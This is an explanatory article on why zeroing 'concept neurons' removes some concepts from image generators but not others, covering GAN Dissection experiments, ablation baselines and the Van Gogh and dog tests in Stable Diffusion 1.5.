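# Why zeroing concept neurons removes some concepts from generative networks and not others

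## What a concept neuron is and what zeroing one tests

Some image generators contain small groups of artificial neurons that seem to represent a concept a person could name, and researchers have tried to remove such concepts by setting the neurons to zero. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, did this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model. Zeroing 23 neurons removed Van Gogh's style but also harmed unrelated pictures. Zeroing the 14 neurons they had found for "dog" did not stop the model from producing dogs.

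Zeroing concept neurons is part of the wider field of concept erasure, which means changing a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen style, object, face or kind of explicit content. In their survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) point out that erasure methods generally assume a network keeps its concepts at least partly separate. Zeroing neurons is the bluntest test of that assumption. The meaning of the result depends on how one defines a neuron and what one had claimed about it.

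### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each number that a layer puts out belongs to one neuron, or unit, and the usual recipe for it is

y_j = f(w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + b_j)

Here the x's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are weights, b_j is a constant and f is a simple fixed curve. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every picture. The neuron's activation, y_j, changes with the input. In a convolutional layer, the most common kind in image networks, the same unit runs at every position of a grid, so its output is a map of numbers, called a channel. Zeroing the channel sets every number in the map to zero.

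### From random numbers to a picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator makes pictures, the discriminator sorts them from real photographs, and training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Only the generator is useful after training. In a single pass, it turns a list of random numbers, often 512 of them, into a small grid with hundreds of channels, enlarges the grid layer by layer, and converts the channels into red, green and blue values in the last layer.

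Diffusion models have largely displaced GANs for turning text into pictures. In training, the computer mixes a picture x_0 with random noise ε in a known proportion,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

and the network has to estimate ε from the mixture x_t. The larger t is, the smaller ᾱ_t and the noisier the mixture. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again, each time taking away part of the noise it estimates; Mansi and colleagues used 40 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Newer flow-matching models estimate a direction of travel from noise to picture in place of the noise itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, give both kinds one description: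 a network receives the current state, the time and the prompt, and a sampler uses its prediction to update the state. A neuron zeroed throughout is therefore missing at every step, and the steps build on each other.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. The network that does the denoising is either a U-Net, which shrinks the grid through a series of layers and then enlarges it again, or a transformer, which treats the picture as a set of patches. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net, the words act on the picture through cross-attention layers. Each of these has three weight matrices. The query matrix produces a vector Q for every position in the picture, while the key and value matrices produce vectors K and V for every word. The layer then computes

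Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors and softmax turns the matching scores into proportions that add up to one. A position takes most from the words whose keys match its query. It follows that neurons in the three matrices do different work. Zeroing one output of the key matrix drops a term from the matching score, and so changes where in the picture "dog" has influence. Zeroing one output of the value matrix removes part of what the word delivers once it gets there.

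A feed-forward layer follows attention and processes each position separately. One matrix expands the position's list of numbers, and a second compresses it. In Stable Diffusion, half of the expanded numbers multiply the other half, so one neuron can act as a gate for another.

Samplers also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Under classifier-free guidance the network runs twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with empty text, and the sampler uses

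guided prediction = e_empty + s · (e_prompt − e_empty)

with s, the guidance scale, at 7.5 in the work of Mansi and colleagues. This matters for ablation. If zeroing a neuron shifts both predictions by the same amount δ, the guided prediction shifts by δ. If zeroing shifts only the prediction made with the prompt, the guided prediction shifts by 7.5δ. Within a single step, then, guidance magnifies the loss of any neuron that works only when the prompt calls for it.

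### What papers count as one neuron

"Neuron" ordinarily means a unit or channel. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the word this way and looks for concept neurons among the outputs that follow the last convolution in each residual block of the U-Net, a total of 22 layers.

*Cones* (2023) defines a neuron as a single weight θ in the key and value matrices, and counts it as a concept neuron if θ·∂L/∂θ > 0, where L is the loss for the subject in question. A small reduction in such a weight lowers the loss, so the model reproduces the subject better. Someone trying to erase the subject would look for weights with nearly the opposite effect. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses "neuron" to mean a column of a cross-attention matrix, which is larger than a single weight but smaller than the whole matrix.

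Li and colleagues use a much larger unit. Their "Unit Neuron" is a linear module (a complete weight matrix with all its outputs). They select modules by comparing the response to a prompt that names the concept with the response to empty text.

The fourth unit is the feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each activation pattern with few active elements. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) applies one to the text encoder to remove unwanted content from the prompt's representation before it reaches the U-Net. Features are not usually called neurons, but comparisons of methods include both. Switching off one feature changes many of the original network's units at once.

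Counts from different papers therefore measure different things. One of the value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 768 inputs and 320 outputs, so it has 245,760 weights. If a neuron is a single weight, as in *Cones*, fourteen neurons are 14 weights. If a neuron is an output unit, fourteen of them involve 10,752 weights, and if it is a whole module of this size, about 3.4 million. Usage can also vary within a paper. Mansi and colleagues define a concept neuron as one parameter of a query, key or value matrix, but describe their test as zeroing its activation, and a single weight has no activation. *ConceptPrune* (2024) describes its method as pruning neurons that specialise in a concept, while Li and colleagues describe the same method as scoring individual weights in the second matrix of the feed-forward layers.

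### Four claims about a neuron

"This is a dog neuron" can mean that the neuron's activation rises when the prompt or picture involves a dog (selectivity). It can mean that the model fails to produce dogs without the neuron (necessity), or that switching the neuron on puts a dog in the picture (sufficiency). Or it can mean that the neuron serves nothing except dogs (exclusivity). People slide easily from one of these to the next, yet none of them implies another. Imagine a toy generator with four neurons of interest:

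| Neuron | Activity | Set to zero | Forced on | The only claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High for dogs, lawns and golf courses; adds grass | Dogs remain, all grass goes | Grass, no dog | Selectivity |
| B | The same for every prompt; carries brightness | Every picture turns black | A brighter picture, no dog | Necessity |
| C | High for "kennel" only; adds a kennel with a dog in it | The prompt "dog" still gives dogs, kennels go | A kennel with a dog | Sufficiency |
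| D | The same for every prompt, but a gate passes it on only where there is a dog; colours the collar | Collars lose their colour, nothing else changes | No effect unless a dog is present | Exclusivity |

Each claim needs its own test. Recording activations is enough to test selectivity. Zeroing the neuron under dog prompts tests necessity, and zeroing it under prompts for cats, boats and portraits tests exclusivity. Testing sufficiency requires forcing the neuron on in a picture that would otherwise have no dog. A search that ranks neurons by their activity on dog prompts would find A and miss the other three.

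Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, turn three of the four into scores. Let M be a measure of the behaviour, for instance how often a detector finds a dog, and S the set of components under test. Necessity is then

1 − (average M with S replaced) / (average M of the untouched model)

and sufficiency is the average M with everything outside S replaced, again divided by that of the untouched model. The survey also gives a version of sufficiency closer to the toy case, in which one copies the activations of S from a run that contains the concept into a run that does not, and looks for the concept in the output. Exclusivity corresponds roughly to their specificity score, the size of the effect on the target divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a list of control behaviours.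 If zeroing lowers the dog score by 0.6, the cat score by 0.2 and the boat score not at all, specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Leave cats off the list and it rises to 1. The score is only as good as the choice of controls.

Exclusivity can fail because a neuron carries unrelated concepts. This is usually called polysemanticity, though Mansi and colleagues call it multiplexing. Superposition, discussed later, is a theory of why it happens. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two concepts and intervening on it affects both.

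Whether a set of neurons is necessary depends on the rest of the network. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a dog, zeroing one leaves the dog in the output and zeroing both removes it. A failed removal shows that the network can produce the concept without the chosen set, but the set may still contribute substantially in the intact model. Barez and colleagues report, mainly from work on language models, that a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour.

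### Zero, the mean and pruning

A neuron has activation a(x) on input x. Zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0 on every input. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a chosen set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input drawn at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing it with the constant that least reduces the model's performance.

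These interventions are temporary, whereas pruning sets weights to zero permanently. Zeroing a unit's output has the same effect as pruning every weight that leads out of it. If the weights leading into the unit are pruned instead, it still outputs f(b_j), which may not be zero. Pruning a single weight removes only one term from the receiving unit's input sum.

Zero may be a value the neuron never takes. Suppose a neuron sits at 5 on most prompts and rises to 5.2 when the prompt mentions a dog. The extra 0.2 carries the information about dogs. Zeroing removes it, but also removes the steady 5 that the next layer relies on, whether the prompt is about dogs, boats or portraits. Replacing the activation with its mean removes little besides the 0.2. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) makes the same objection to zeroing, that an unusual zero can itself send a strong signal to later layers. *The Hydra Effect*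 (2023) notes that zeroing typically puts a network outside its normal range unless training included randomly dropping layers. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) observes that activations often cluster around one peak, and uses that peak as the replacement value.

When zeroing a set of neurons spoils unrelated pictures, the neurons may have helped generate those pictures too, or the zeros may have disrupted the layers downstream. Repeating the test with each neuron set to its mean activation helps distinguish these explanations, though the mean does not always do less damage than zero. In language models, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeroing more damaging, since the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018)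 found the opposite in convolutional networks that classify small images, where zeroing did significantly less damage than the mean. A plausible reason is that units in such networks are often inactive, which makes zero a common value and the mean a rare one, but this has to be checked for each layer.

Mean replacement also has a weakness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it deletes what varies across the chosen inputs and keeps what they share. If we average a neuron's activation over only Van Gogh prompts, the replacement value will preserve whatever the neuron contributes to the style.

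### Why the comparison needs a random set

Any large enough damage to a generator will lower the number of dogs a detector finds, because the images become unrecognizable. To show that particular neurons matter, an experimenter has to compare zeroing them with zeroing an equally large random set, as Barez and colleagues also recommend for tests of necessity. *OrthoEraser* (2026) reports such a control in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unmodified model produced 646 detections of sensitive content. Suppressing random neurons reduced this to 598 (7 percent), and the full erasure method reduced it to 5. The gap is large, but the full method does more than zero its chosen neurons. Amplifying those neurons raised the count to 691, which shows that they can strengthen the content in a model that already produces plenty of it, but not that they are sufficient to produce it.

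Zeroing neurons can also damage pictures without removing the concept. *Finding NeMo* (2024) looked for the neurons behind memorised training images, which a diffusion model reproduces almost exactly. Switching off many neurons in the convolutional and fully connected layers, including a random half of a convolutional layer in one test, made the pictures visibly worse, but the model still reproduced the memorised images. An experiment should therefore measure picture quality separately from the presence of the concept. The random set used for comparison should also come from the same layers as the chosen set and have similar typical activations, because almost any chosen set would look important compared with a few neurons that were already nearly inactive.

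## Switching off units in image-generating GANs

The first experiments of this kind used GANs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) presented what they believed to be the first systematic study of how a GAN's generator represents a scene, and much of their work consisted of setting units to zero. They used Progressive GANs that produced 256 × 256 pixel images, each trained on photographs of a single kind of scene, such as bedrooms, kitchens or church exteriors. The networks took no prompt, and a bedroom generator could produce only bedrooms. Even in these simple generators, some objects vanished when their units were set to zero and others stayed. The possible reasons are easier to separate here than in Stable Diffusion.

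### Matching units to objects

A unit here is a channel. Most of the work concerns the fourth convolutional layer, which has 512 units, each with an 8 × 8 map of activations. To find out whether a unit goes with sofas, Bau and colleagues enlarged its map to the size of the picture and marked every pixel where the value exceeded a threshold. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, marked the sofas. The score for unit u and class c is the intersection over union of the two masks:

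IoU(u, c) = (average number of pixels in both masks) / (average number of pixels in at least one)

Suppose the unit is above its threshold on 300 pixels, the sofa covers 400, and 200 pixels are in both. The union is 300 + 400 − 200 = 500 pixels, so the IoU is 200/500 = 0.4. The threshold was chosen on a separate set of pictures to make the unit's mask as informative as possible about the object's mask.

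One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. The best-known sofa unit, in a living-room generator, reached 0.29. To be labelled, a unit needed only an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75. Two masks of 1,000 pixels each meet the first condition if they share just 96 pixels, and they easily meet the second because both are blank over most of the picture. In the fourth layer of the living-room generator, 245 of the 512 units had a label: 86 for objects, 149 for parts of objects and 10 for materials. The first layer had almost no labelled units, and from the tenth layer on the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

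Human raters largely agreed with the automatic labels. When raters saw the pictures that activated each unit most, at least half of them used the same word for 201 of the 512 units. The automatic method had labelled 154 of those, and a second group of raters accepted 149 of the labels. In one of the five rejected cases, raters had called the unit "sofa" after seeing its 20 strongest pictures, but across 1,000 pictures it matched ceilings more often. Each unit also received only its best label, so a unit that matched ceilings and sofas about equally would be listed under just one of them. The matching stage therefore tests whether a unit is selective for a concept, but gives little evidence of whether the unit is exclusive to that concept.

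### Single units against random directions

Such a match would mean little if every mixture of units matched a concept equally well. Bau, Zhou and colleagues had tested this a year earlier in *Network Dissection*, which Bau (2021) reprints in his doctoral thesis. They used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier they had trained to recognise kinds of places.

The test replaces the units with mixtures of units without losing any information. Take two units with activations a and b, the first high for trees and the second for beds, and replace them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. One can still solve for a and b, but the first new number now rises for trees and beds alike. Bau and his co-authors did this to all 256 units at once with a random rotation Q. If f(x) is the original list of activations and g is the rest of the network, then

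g(Qᵀ · Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

so a network that first undoes the rotation classifies exactly as before. If nameable concepts lay in most directions, the rotated layer should have matched about as many of them as the original. It matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations gave smaller losses.

The result makes zeroing single units a reasonable experiment. If a concept lies along a few units, zeroing them removes most of it, whereas zeroing 20 units would remove only 20/256, or 8 percent, of the squared length of a concept spread evenly over all 256. But the alignment depends on training. When the researchers added batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, the layer matched far fewer concepts while its accuracy stayed about the same. An aligned unit may also respond to more than one concept, as did a unit in another of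 their classifiers that responded to both horses and dogs. All of these networks were classifiers, so the test supports the same assumption about generators only by analogy.

### Forcing units off and on

In the second stage, Bau and colleagues intervened on the generator. Call the chosen set of units U, the activations of all the other units r_rest, and the remaining layers f. They compared two versions of each picture:

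x_off = f(0, r_rest)  and  x_on = f(k, r_rest)

where k holds the typical activation of each unit in U at places where the object is present. If s_c is the share of pixels that the segmentation network assigns to class c, the average causal effect of U is

δ = average s_c(x_on) − average s_c(x_off)

divided by the usual share of the class, so that rare and common objects are comparable. Say doors usually cover 2 percent of the tested area, 8 percent with the door units on and 0.5 percent with them off. The effect is 7.5/2 = 3.75. Most of it comes from adding doors, since switching the units off could never remove more than the original 2 percent. A high δ thus mixes sufficiency with necessity.

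Single units rarely controlled an object by themselves, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test. The researchers therefore gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 that set how strongly they intervened on it. They initialized the coefficients in proportion to the IoU scores, adjusted them by gradient descent to raise δ, with a penalty that kept them low, and took the 20 units with the highest coefficients. Half the locations used in the search contained the object, which favored units that removed it, and the other half lacked it, which favored units that could add it. The resulting set is specific to one class and one generator but is the same for every picture.

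### The conference-room experiment

Bau and colleagues applied this procedure to five kinds of object in a GAN that generates images of conference rooms: people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs. For each kind, they zeroed 20 of 512 units, about 4 percent, and measured the fraction of its pixels that disappeared over 1,000 random images. This removed most of the pixels belonging to people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

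All five sets of units were the same size and came from the same network by the same search, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the general damage from zeroing units. It could still reflect how well the search worked for each class. Counting lost pixels can also mislead, because a generator that draws every chair at half its area loses as many chair pixels as one that leaves out half the chairs, but only the second brings any picture closer to having no chairs. Concept erasure depends on whether the object is still recognisable, and by that standard the table and chair sets failed.

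The same object could also be easy to remove from one generator and hard to remove from another. Zeroing 20 window units in each of five generators removed windows easily from conference rooms but less easily from the other scenes. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs had been in conference rooms. Windows sometimes shrank, became fewer, or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings.

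### Objects the scene requires

Bau and colleagues proposed that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative. Conference rooms have chairs more or less by definition. Bedrooms have windows, which the researchers attributed to building codes, while curtains and people are optional.

They offered this as a hypothesis and did not explain how it might work in the network. Possibly, if nearly every training photograph contains chairs, no unit has to encode whether there are any. The later layers could produce chairs by default, while the fourth layer determines only where they stand and how many there are. Zeroing the chair units would then make the chairs smaller and sparser without removing them, which is roughly what happened.

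If the hypothesis is right, an object should be harder to remove the larger the share of training photographs that contain it. The segmentation network could measure that share for every class in every scene. A more direct test would be to train a second bedroom generator on a set of photographs in which half show no window. If lack of choice is the reason, windows should then be much easier to remove.

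A rival explanation is that chairs and tables are spread over more units than the 20 that were set to zero. *GAN Dissection* gives some support for this. The living-room generator had 65 sofa units in its fourth layer, and the dining-room generator had 31 units for tables and their parts in its third. If conference-room chairs also had 65 units, the ablation would have left 45 of them untouched. In *On the Units of GANs*, a shorter account of the same work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) wrote that "not every object has a simple causal encoding". This sounds closer to the rival explanation, though they gave the lack of choice as the reason.

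Zeroing more units would help distinguish the two explanations. If the chairs are merely spread across many units, zeroing 40, 60 or 80 chair units should eventually remove them and leave the walls and people in place. If later layers supply chairs by default, some chairs should remain until the damage spoils the whole room. The published comparison stops at 20 units, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. The windows don't show this either, because the bedroom and conference-room generators are separate networks, and windows may simply occupy more units in the bedroom generator. Both explanations could also be true, since a network may learn to use many units for an object that appears in every photograph.

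An object's appearance may matter too. In *Analysis of GANs*, a student project, Gurnani and Wu tried to add windows by forcing on the ten units they had most often found active at windows. Something like a window appeared in six of ten conference rooms but only two of ten churches, and the students suspected that a few units can more easily control large, bright, rectangular windows. Chairs were harder to add. Parts of a chair appeared in three of ten dining rooms, and no chair appeared in any of ten restaurants. The samples are tiny and the project tested only insertion, but the students' explanation would also fit the removal result in conference rooms, where the large, flat windows disappeared but the chairs, which have more complicated shapes, remained.

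### Trees and doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues took a GAN that generates church exteriors and zeroed the 20 fourth-layer units that best matched trees. Tree pixels fell by 53.3 percent over 10,000 images, while the buildings stayed the same. Zeroing smaller sets of tree units removed fewer tree pixels.

A church can do without trees, so on the lack-of-choice account they should have been easy to remove, yet nearly half the tree pixels remained. This is some evidence that trees are spread across many units, but the researchers chose the 20 units by IoU rather than by the causal search, and a better set of 20 might have removed more. The same study found similar evidence in a kitchen generator. One unit predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy (chance is 50) whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator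 also produced large windows when that unit was inactive, so other units can evidently produce them without it.

When trees vanished, the walls and windows they had covered appeared. Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator computes more of the building than the final image shows. The later layers might instead fill the gap with whatever suits the surroundings, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the final image alone.

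The door experiments show how strongly the later layers affect the result. The researchers forced on 20 door units in the fourth layer at a single grid position, and in the 2020 study they repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures. This often produced a door on a building, in a size and style that suited the wall, most readily where there was already a window. It almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. Activating the door units is therefore enough to produce a door only in a suitable context.

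In the earlier study, Bau and colleagues followed the change through the network. It grew from layer to layer up to the twelfth, and grew more near buildings than near trees or sky. They left open how the later layers suppress a door in the sky. The door experiments show only that layers can cancel an object where it does not belong. Such layers might also restore an object where the scene requires one, which the lack-of-choice explanation for chairs depends on.

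### Artifact units and their random control

The cleanest removal in *GAN Dissection* was of visible flaws in generated pictures of bedrooms. Some of the generator's units were most active in flawed pictures. By looking at the ten pictures that activated each of 512 units most strongly, a person could pick out 20 such units in about ten minutes. Zeroing them removed the flaws and left the rest of the picture alone.

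Bau and colleagues measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower value means a closer match. They also asked people whether the original or the altered picture looked more realistic.

| Fourth-layer units set to zero | FID | Altered picture preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
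| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Zeroing the random set had no measurable effect, so the improvement came from the choice of units. Each FID value was computed from 10,000 generated pictures in which the artifact units were highly active, so the improvement for an average picture would be smaller. In their short account, Bau and colleagues reported different figures but the same pattern. FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11 when they zeroed the artifact units, but only to 52.27 when they zeroed random units.

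The control is also relevant to the objects that resisted removal, because it shows that zeroing 4 percent of this layer does not in itself ruin the pictures, at least when the units are chosen at random. Those 20 units may still have contributed to the pictures, since FID measures a large collection as a whole and would hardly change if a lamp were missing from some of the bedrooms.

To find the flawed units automatically, the researchers also computed a separate FID for the images that activated each unit most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 picked by hand. In *An Interactive Tuning Method for Generator Networks Trained by GAN*, Zhou and Yamaguchi later let a user mark an unwanted region and then ablated the units most related to it, so no segmentation network was needed. However, flaws may be unusually easy to remove by ablation. No scene requires them, so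 removing them would be possible under either explanation of why chairs are hard to remove.

### From scene generators to prompted models

A GAN of this kind takes no prompt, so its training determines whether a conference room must have chairs, and this holds for every picture. A text-to-image model has learned from pictures with and without dogs, so a dog is optional until the prompt includes the word, which makes it more or less required. Zeroing 14 neurons failed to stop Stable Diffusion from drawing dogs, but there the pressure to draw the object came from the prompt, whereas for the conference-room chairs it comes from the training scenes. Experiments on an unprompted generator can't show whether these two pressures have the same effect on ablation.

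Progressive GANs also differ from Stable Diffusion in how information moves through the network. Everything in a Progressive GAN's picture passes through the fourth layer once, while Stable Diffusion applies the prompt at many layers and at every denoising step. The prompt can therefore reintroduce a concept that was removed in one place, though the GAN experiments don't measure how often this would happen.

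These results also provide little evidence about how concepts share units. A network that generates only churches has 512 units in one layer for a short list of things, mostly trees, sky, grass and parts of buildings. A model that generates nearly anything may have to use the same units for many more concepts, so the finding that buildings survive the loss of tree units may not hold for it.

Finally, the method does not work for styles. Intersection over union works only when part of the image shows the concept and the rest does not, but Van Gogh's brushwork covers the whole picture. Finding neurons for a style requires a different kind of score, computed from the model's response to prompts.

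## The Van Gogh and dog experiment in Stable Diffusion

Gradients provide a score, called saliency, that works for styles as well as objects. The gradient ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which a measure L changes when a weight θ changes slightly. L can be almost anything computed from the model's output, including how much a picture looks like a Van Gogh. Software calculates the gradients for all the weights at once, so the search takes little compute even in a large model.

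### Zeroing weights to make a subject appear

An early search for concept neurons in Stable Diffusion had the opposite aim to erasure. *Cones* looked in the attention layers of version 1.4 for weights that, once zeroed, would make the model draw a particular subject, such as one cat known from a few photographs. The measure L was a loss with two parts:

L = L_subject + λ · L_prior

The first part is the denoising error on the photographs under a prompt such as "a V* cat", where V* is a made-up word. The second is the error on pictures of other cats, and λ sets how much it counts. If a weight shrinks from θ to αθ, with α slightly below 1, then approximately

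L(αθ) ≈ L(θ) − (1 − α) · θ · ∂L/∂θ

so the loss falls whenever θ·∂L/∂θ is positive. This holds only for small reductions, and zeroing is a large one. *Cones* therefore adds up the product at several points on the way from θ towards zero. In practice, the procedure gives every weight a multiplier that starts at 1, adjusts the multipliers for 1,000 steps to lower the loss, and zeroes the weights whose multipliers have fallen below a threshold.

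For a single subject, this selected about 1.3 percent of the attention weights. Zeroing them made the subject's outline appear in the attention map for V*, and the subject then appeared in the finished picture. Setting the same weights to finely tuned values instead of zero produced pictures of similar quality.

The researchers could also combine the sets for different subjects. When they zeroed the weights for a cat together with those for a wooden pot, the model drew both, and with further tuning it could draw four subjects in one picture. The resemblance to the photographs fell from 0.725 for one subject to 0.653 for four, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It fell further with the three methods used for comparison.

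The cat and the pot shared 2.42 percent of their neurons in one value matrix. *Cones* presents this low overlap as a sign that the sets are well separated, but sets this sparse would overlap little even by chance. Two random sets that each contain 1.3 percent of a matrix share about 0.7 percent of their combined members, so if the cat and pot sets were of average size, they overlapped more than three times as much as chance predicts. A search for both subjects at once produced a set that worked about as well as the cat and pot sets combined but shared only 53.27 percent of its neurons with them. This suggests that many different sets could have the same effect.

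None of this shows how to remove a concept. The search selects a weight if shrinking it helps the model draw the cat, which means that the weight hinders drawing the cat in the unmodified model. A weight needed to draw the cat would have a negative product, so the search would skip it. This particular cat was probably not in the model's training data either. The information about it came from the photographs and is stored in the list of weights to zero, which takes up 1.43 megabytes. Zeroing those weights added the cat to the model, so it isn't evidence that the cat was stored in them beforehand.

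Reversing the sign of the criterion would not be enough to find neurons for erasure either. If zeroing a weight raises the error on photographs of a cat, the model may depend on that weight for every picture.

### How the neurons for Van Gogh and dogs were chosen

In February 2026, Mansi and colleagues posted TRuST, an erasure method that searches the query, key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It removes a concept by fine-tuning, or further training, selected weights. They tried zeroing in a side experiment meant to show that fine-tuning was necessary.

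They built on the saliency score of Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, who used the ordinary denoising error on pictures of the unwanted concept. A weight counted as salient if

|∂L/∂θ| ≥ γ

with γ usually set to the median, so that about half the weights qualified. Fan and his co-authors computed this mask once, from the original model. They then trained only the salient half, so that the model's prediction for the unwanted concept came to match its prediction for a different one.

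Mansi and colleagues objected that an error in predicted noise has no direct connection to the concept. The error on a photograph of a dog also depends on the grass and the light. They used CLIP instead, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. The CLIP score measures how well a generated picture matches its prompt. A parameter counts as a concept neuron if

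g_i > μ + ξ · σ

where g_i is the gradient of the CLIP objective for parameter i, accumulated over a batch of examples, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients, and ξ is a number the researchers choose. They tried three values and settled on 2:

| ξ | Neurons above the threshold | Steps of fine-tuning | Average of removal and retention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 70 | 93.37% |
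| 2 | 15 | 110 | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 300 | 100% |

Removal accuracy is the share of prompts for the erased concept where an image-reading model no longer found the concept in the image. Retention accuracy is the share of other prompts where the same model found what the prompt had asked for. The results come from 300 steps of fine-tuning, and TRuST selects seven neurons afresh at each step, so it could have selected many more than seven in total. The table therefore doesn't show that a concept can depend on only seven neurons.

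The counts are also surprisingly low. The 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have about 31.6 million weights in their query, key and value matrices. If the gradients followed a bell curve, about 700,000 weights would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Real gradients are much more uneven, but they would have to be extraordinarily concentrated for only 15 weights to pass the threshold.

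Perhaps the counts refer to larger units. Each layer divides each of its three matrices into eight parts, called heads, which makes 384 heads across all layers. Mansi and colleagues plot average gradients per head, and 15 of 384 would be an unremarkable 4 percent. This is only a guess, since they define a neuron as a single parameter.

### Zeroing 23 neurons and 14 neurons

Mansi and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had identified to test whether those neurons alone were responsible for a concept. Zeroing the 23 Van Gogh neurons removed his style but also damaged unrelated pictures such as "Realistic Man". The model still generated dogs after the 14 dog neurons were zeroed.

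They suggested that zeroing the Van Gogh neurons may have damaged other pictures because of multiplexing, meaning that these neurons might also carry information about unrelated concepts. They were more definite about the dog result, saying that the 14 neurons held some of the information about dogs but the rest was spread across the network.

Multiplexed neurons and concepts spread over many neurons are both explanations that could apply to Van Gogh and to dogs. A neuron that contributes a little to dogs and a little to many other things is multiplexed, and it is also one of the many neurons over which "dog" is spread.

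The evidence for either explanation consists of example pictures for one style and one object. Mansi and colleagues don't report how often the style disappeared or the dogs remained, and they don't compare the chosen neurons with random ones. These gaps matter less for the dog result, because a few clear dogs are enough to show that the model can draw dogs without those 14 neurons. The Van Gogh result needs the comparison with random neurons, because zeroing a different set of 23 might also have removed the style.

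The contrast between the two concepts is weaker still. The Van Gogh set was more than 50% larger than the dog set, and the experiment did not include the top 14 Van Gogh neurons or the top 23 dog neurons. Viewers also judge styles and objects by different standards. They stop seeing a picture as a Van Gogh once the brushwork becomes smooth, but they still recognize a dog if its ears are misshapen.

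The published examples of collateral damage are all for Van Gogh, so they don't show how zeroing the 14 dog neurons affected unrelated pictures. If it damaged pictures of cats and boats while the dogs survived, the neurons evidently matter to the model, and it must have other ways of drawing dogs. If it changed no pictures at all, the search probably picked neurons that do very little.

Fan and colleagues did include a random control, but for fine-tuning. They made a small diffusion model forget airplanes, once by training the salient weights and once by training a random selection. With the random selection, some pictures generated for "airplane" turned into noise and several pictures of other classes got worse. The salient weights gave better results, so the gradient ranking was somewhat useful there. But the mask covered about half the network, and a ranking can separate the better half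 of the weights from the worse half without putting the right 14 at the top.

It is also unclear what Mansi and colleagues set to zero, because their definition of a neuron does not match their description of the test. If they zeroed individual weights, it is unsurprising that dogs still appeared after they zeroed 14, because each weight in a value matrix supplies only one of 768 terms in a single output. But it would then be very surprising for zeroing 23 weights to remove a style.

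If the experiment instead zeroed the outputs that those weights feed, or whole heads, the Van Gogh result is easier to believe. This could also explain the damage to other pictures, because zeroing a larger unit disables many weights that the search had not selected, and some of those may have been important for "Realistic Man". According to the paper, scripts are provided for all its experiments, so others should be able to check what was zeroed.

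### A large gradient can go with a small effect

Whatever the unit, the ranking was poorly suited to a zeroing test. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change in a weight, but zeroing changes the weight by its whole value. To a first approximation,

change in score from zeroing ≈ −θ · ∂L/∂θ

where L is now a score that is higher when the concept is present. Consider three weights:

| Weight | Value θ | Gradient | Change in score from zeroing |
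|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 10 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

Ranking weights by gradient puts weight A first, but zeroing weight B has 50 times the effect. Weight C has the same gradient as B, but zeroing it strengthens the concept, and zeroing B and C together changes nothing to first order. Zeroing a set of high-gradient weights could therefore leave the dogs in place even if the model relies heavily on some of them.

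The gradient is a better guide for fine-tuning, because training can move a weight well beyond zero. Raising or lowering A by 0.05 changes the score by 0.5, as much as removing B. The ranking in TRuST therefore suits the method it was designed for. The criterion in *Cones* includes the weight, so it fits zeroing better, although its purpose there was to make a subject appear.

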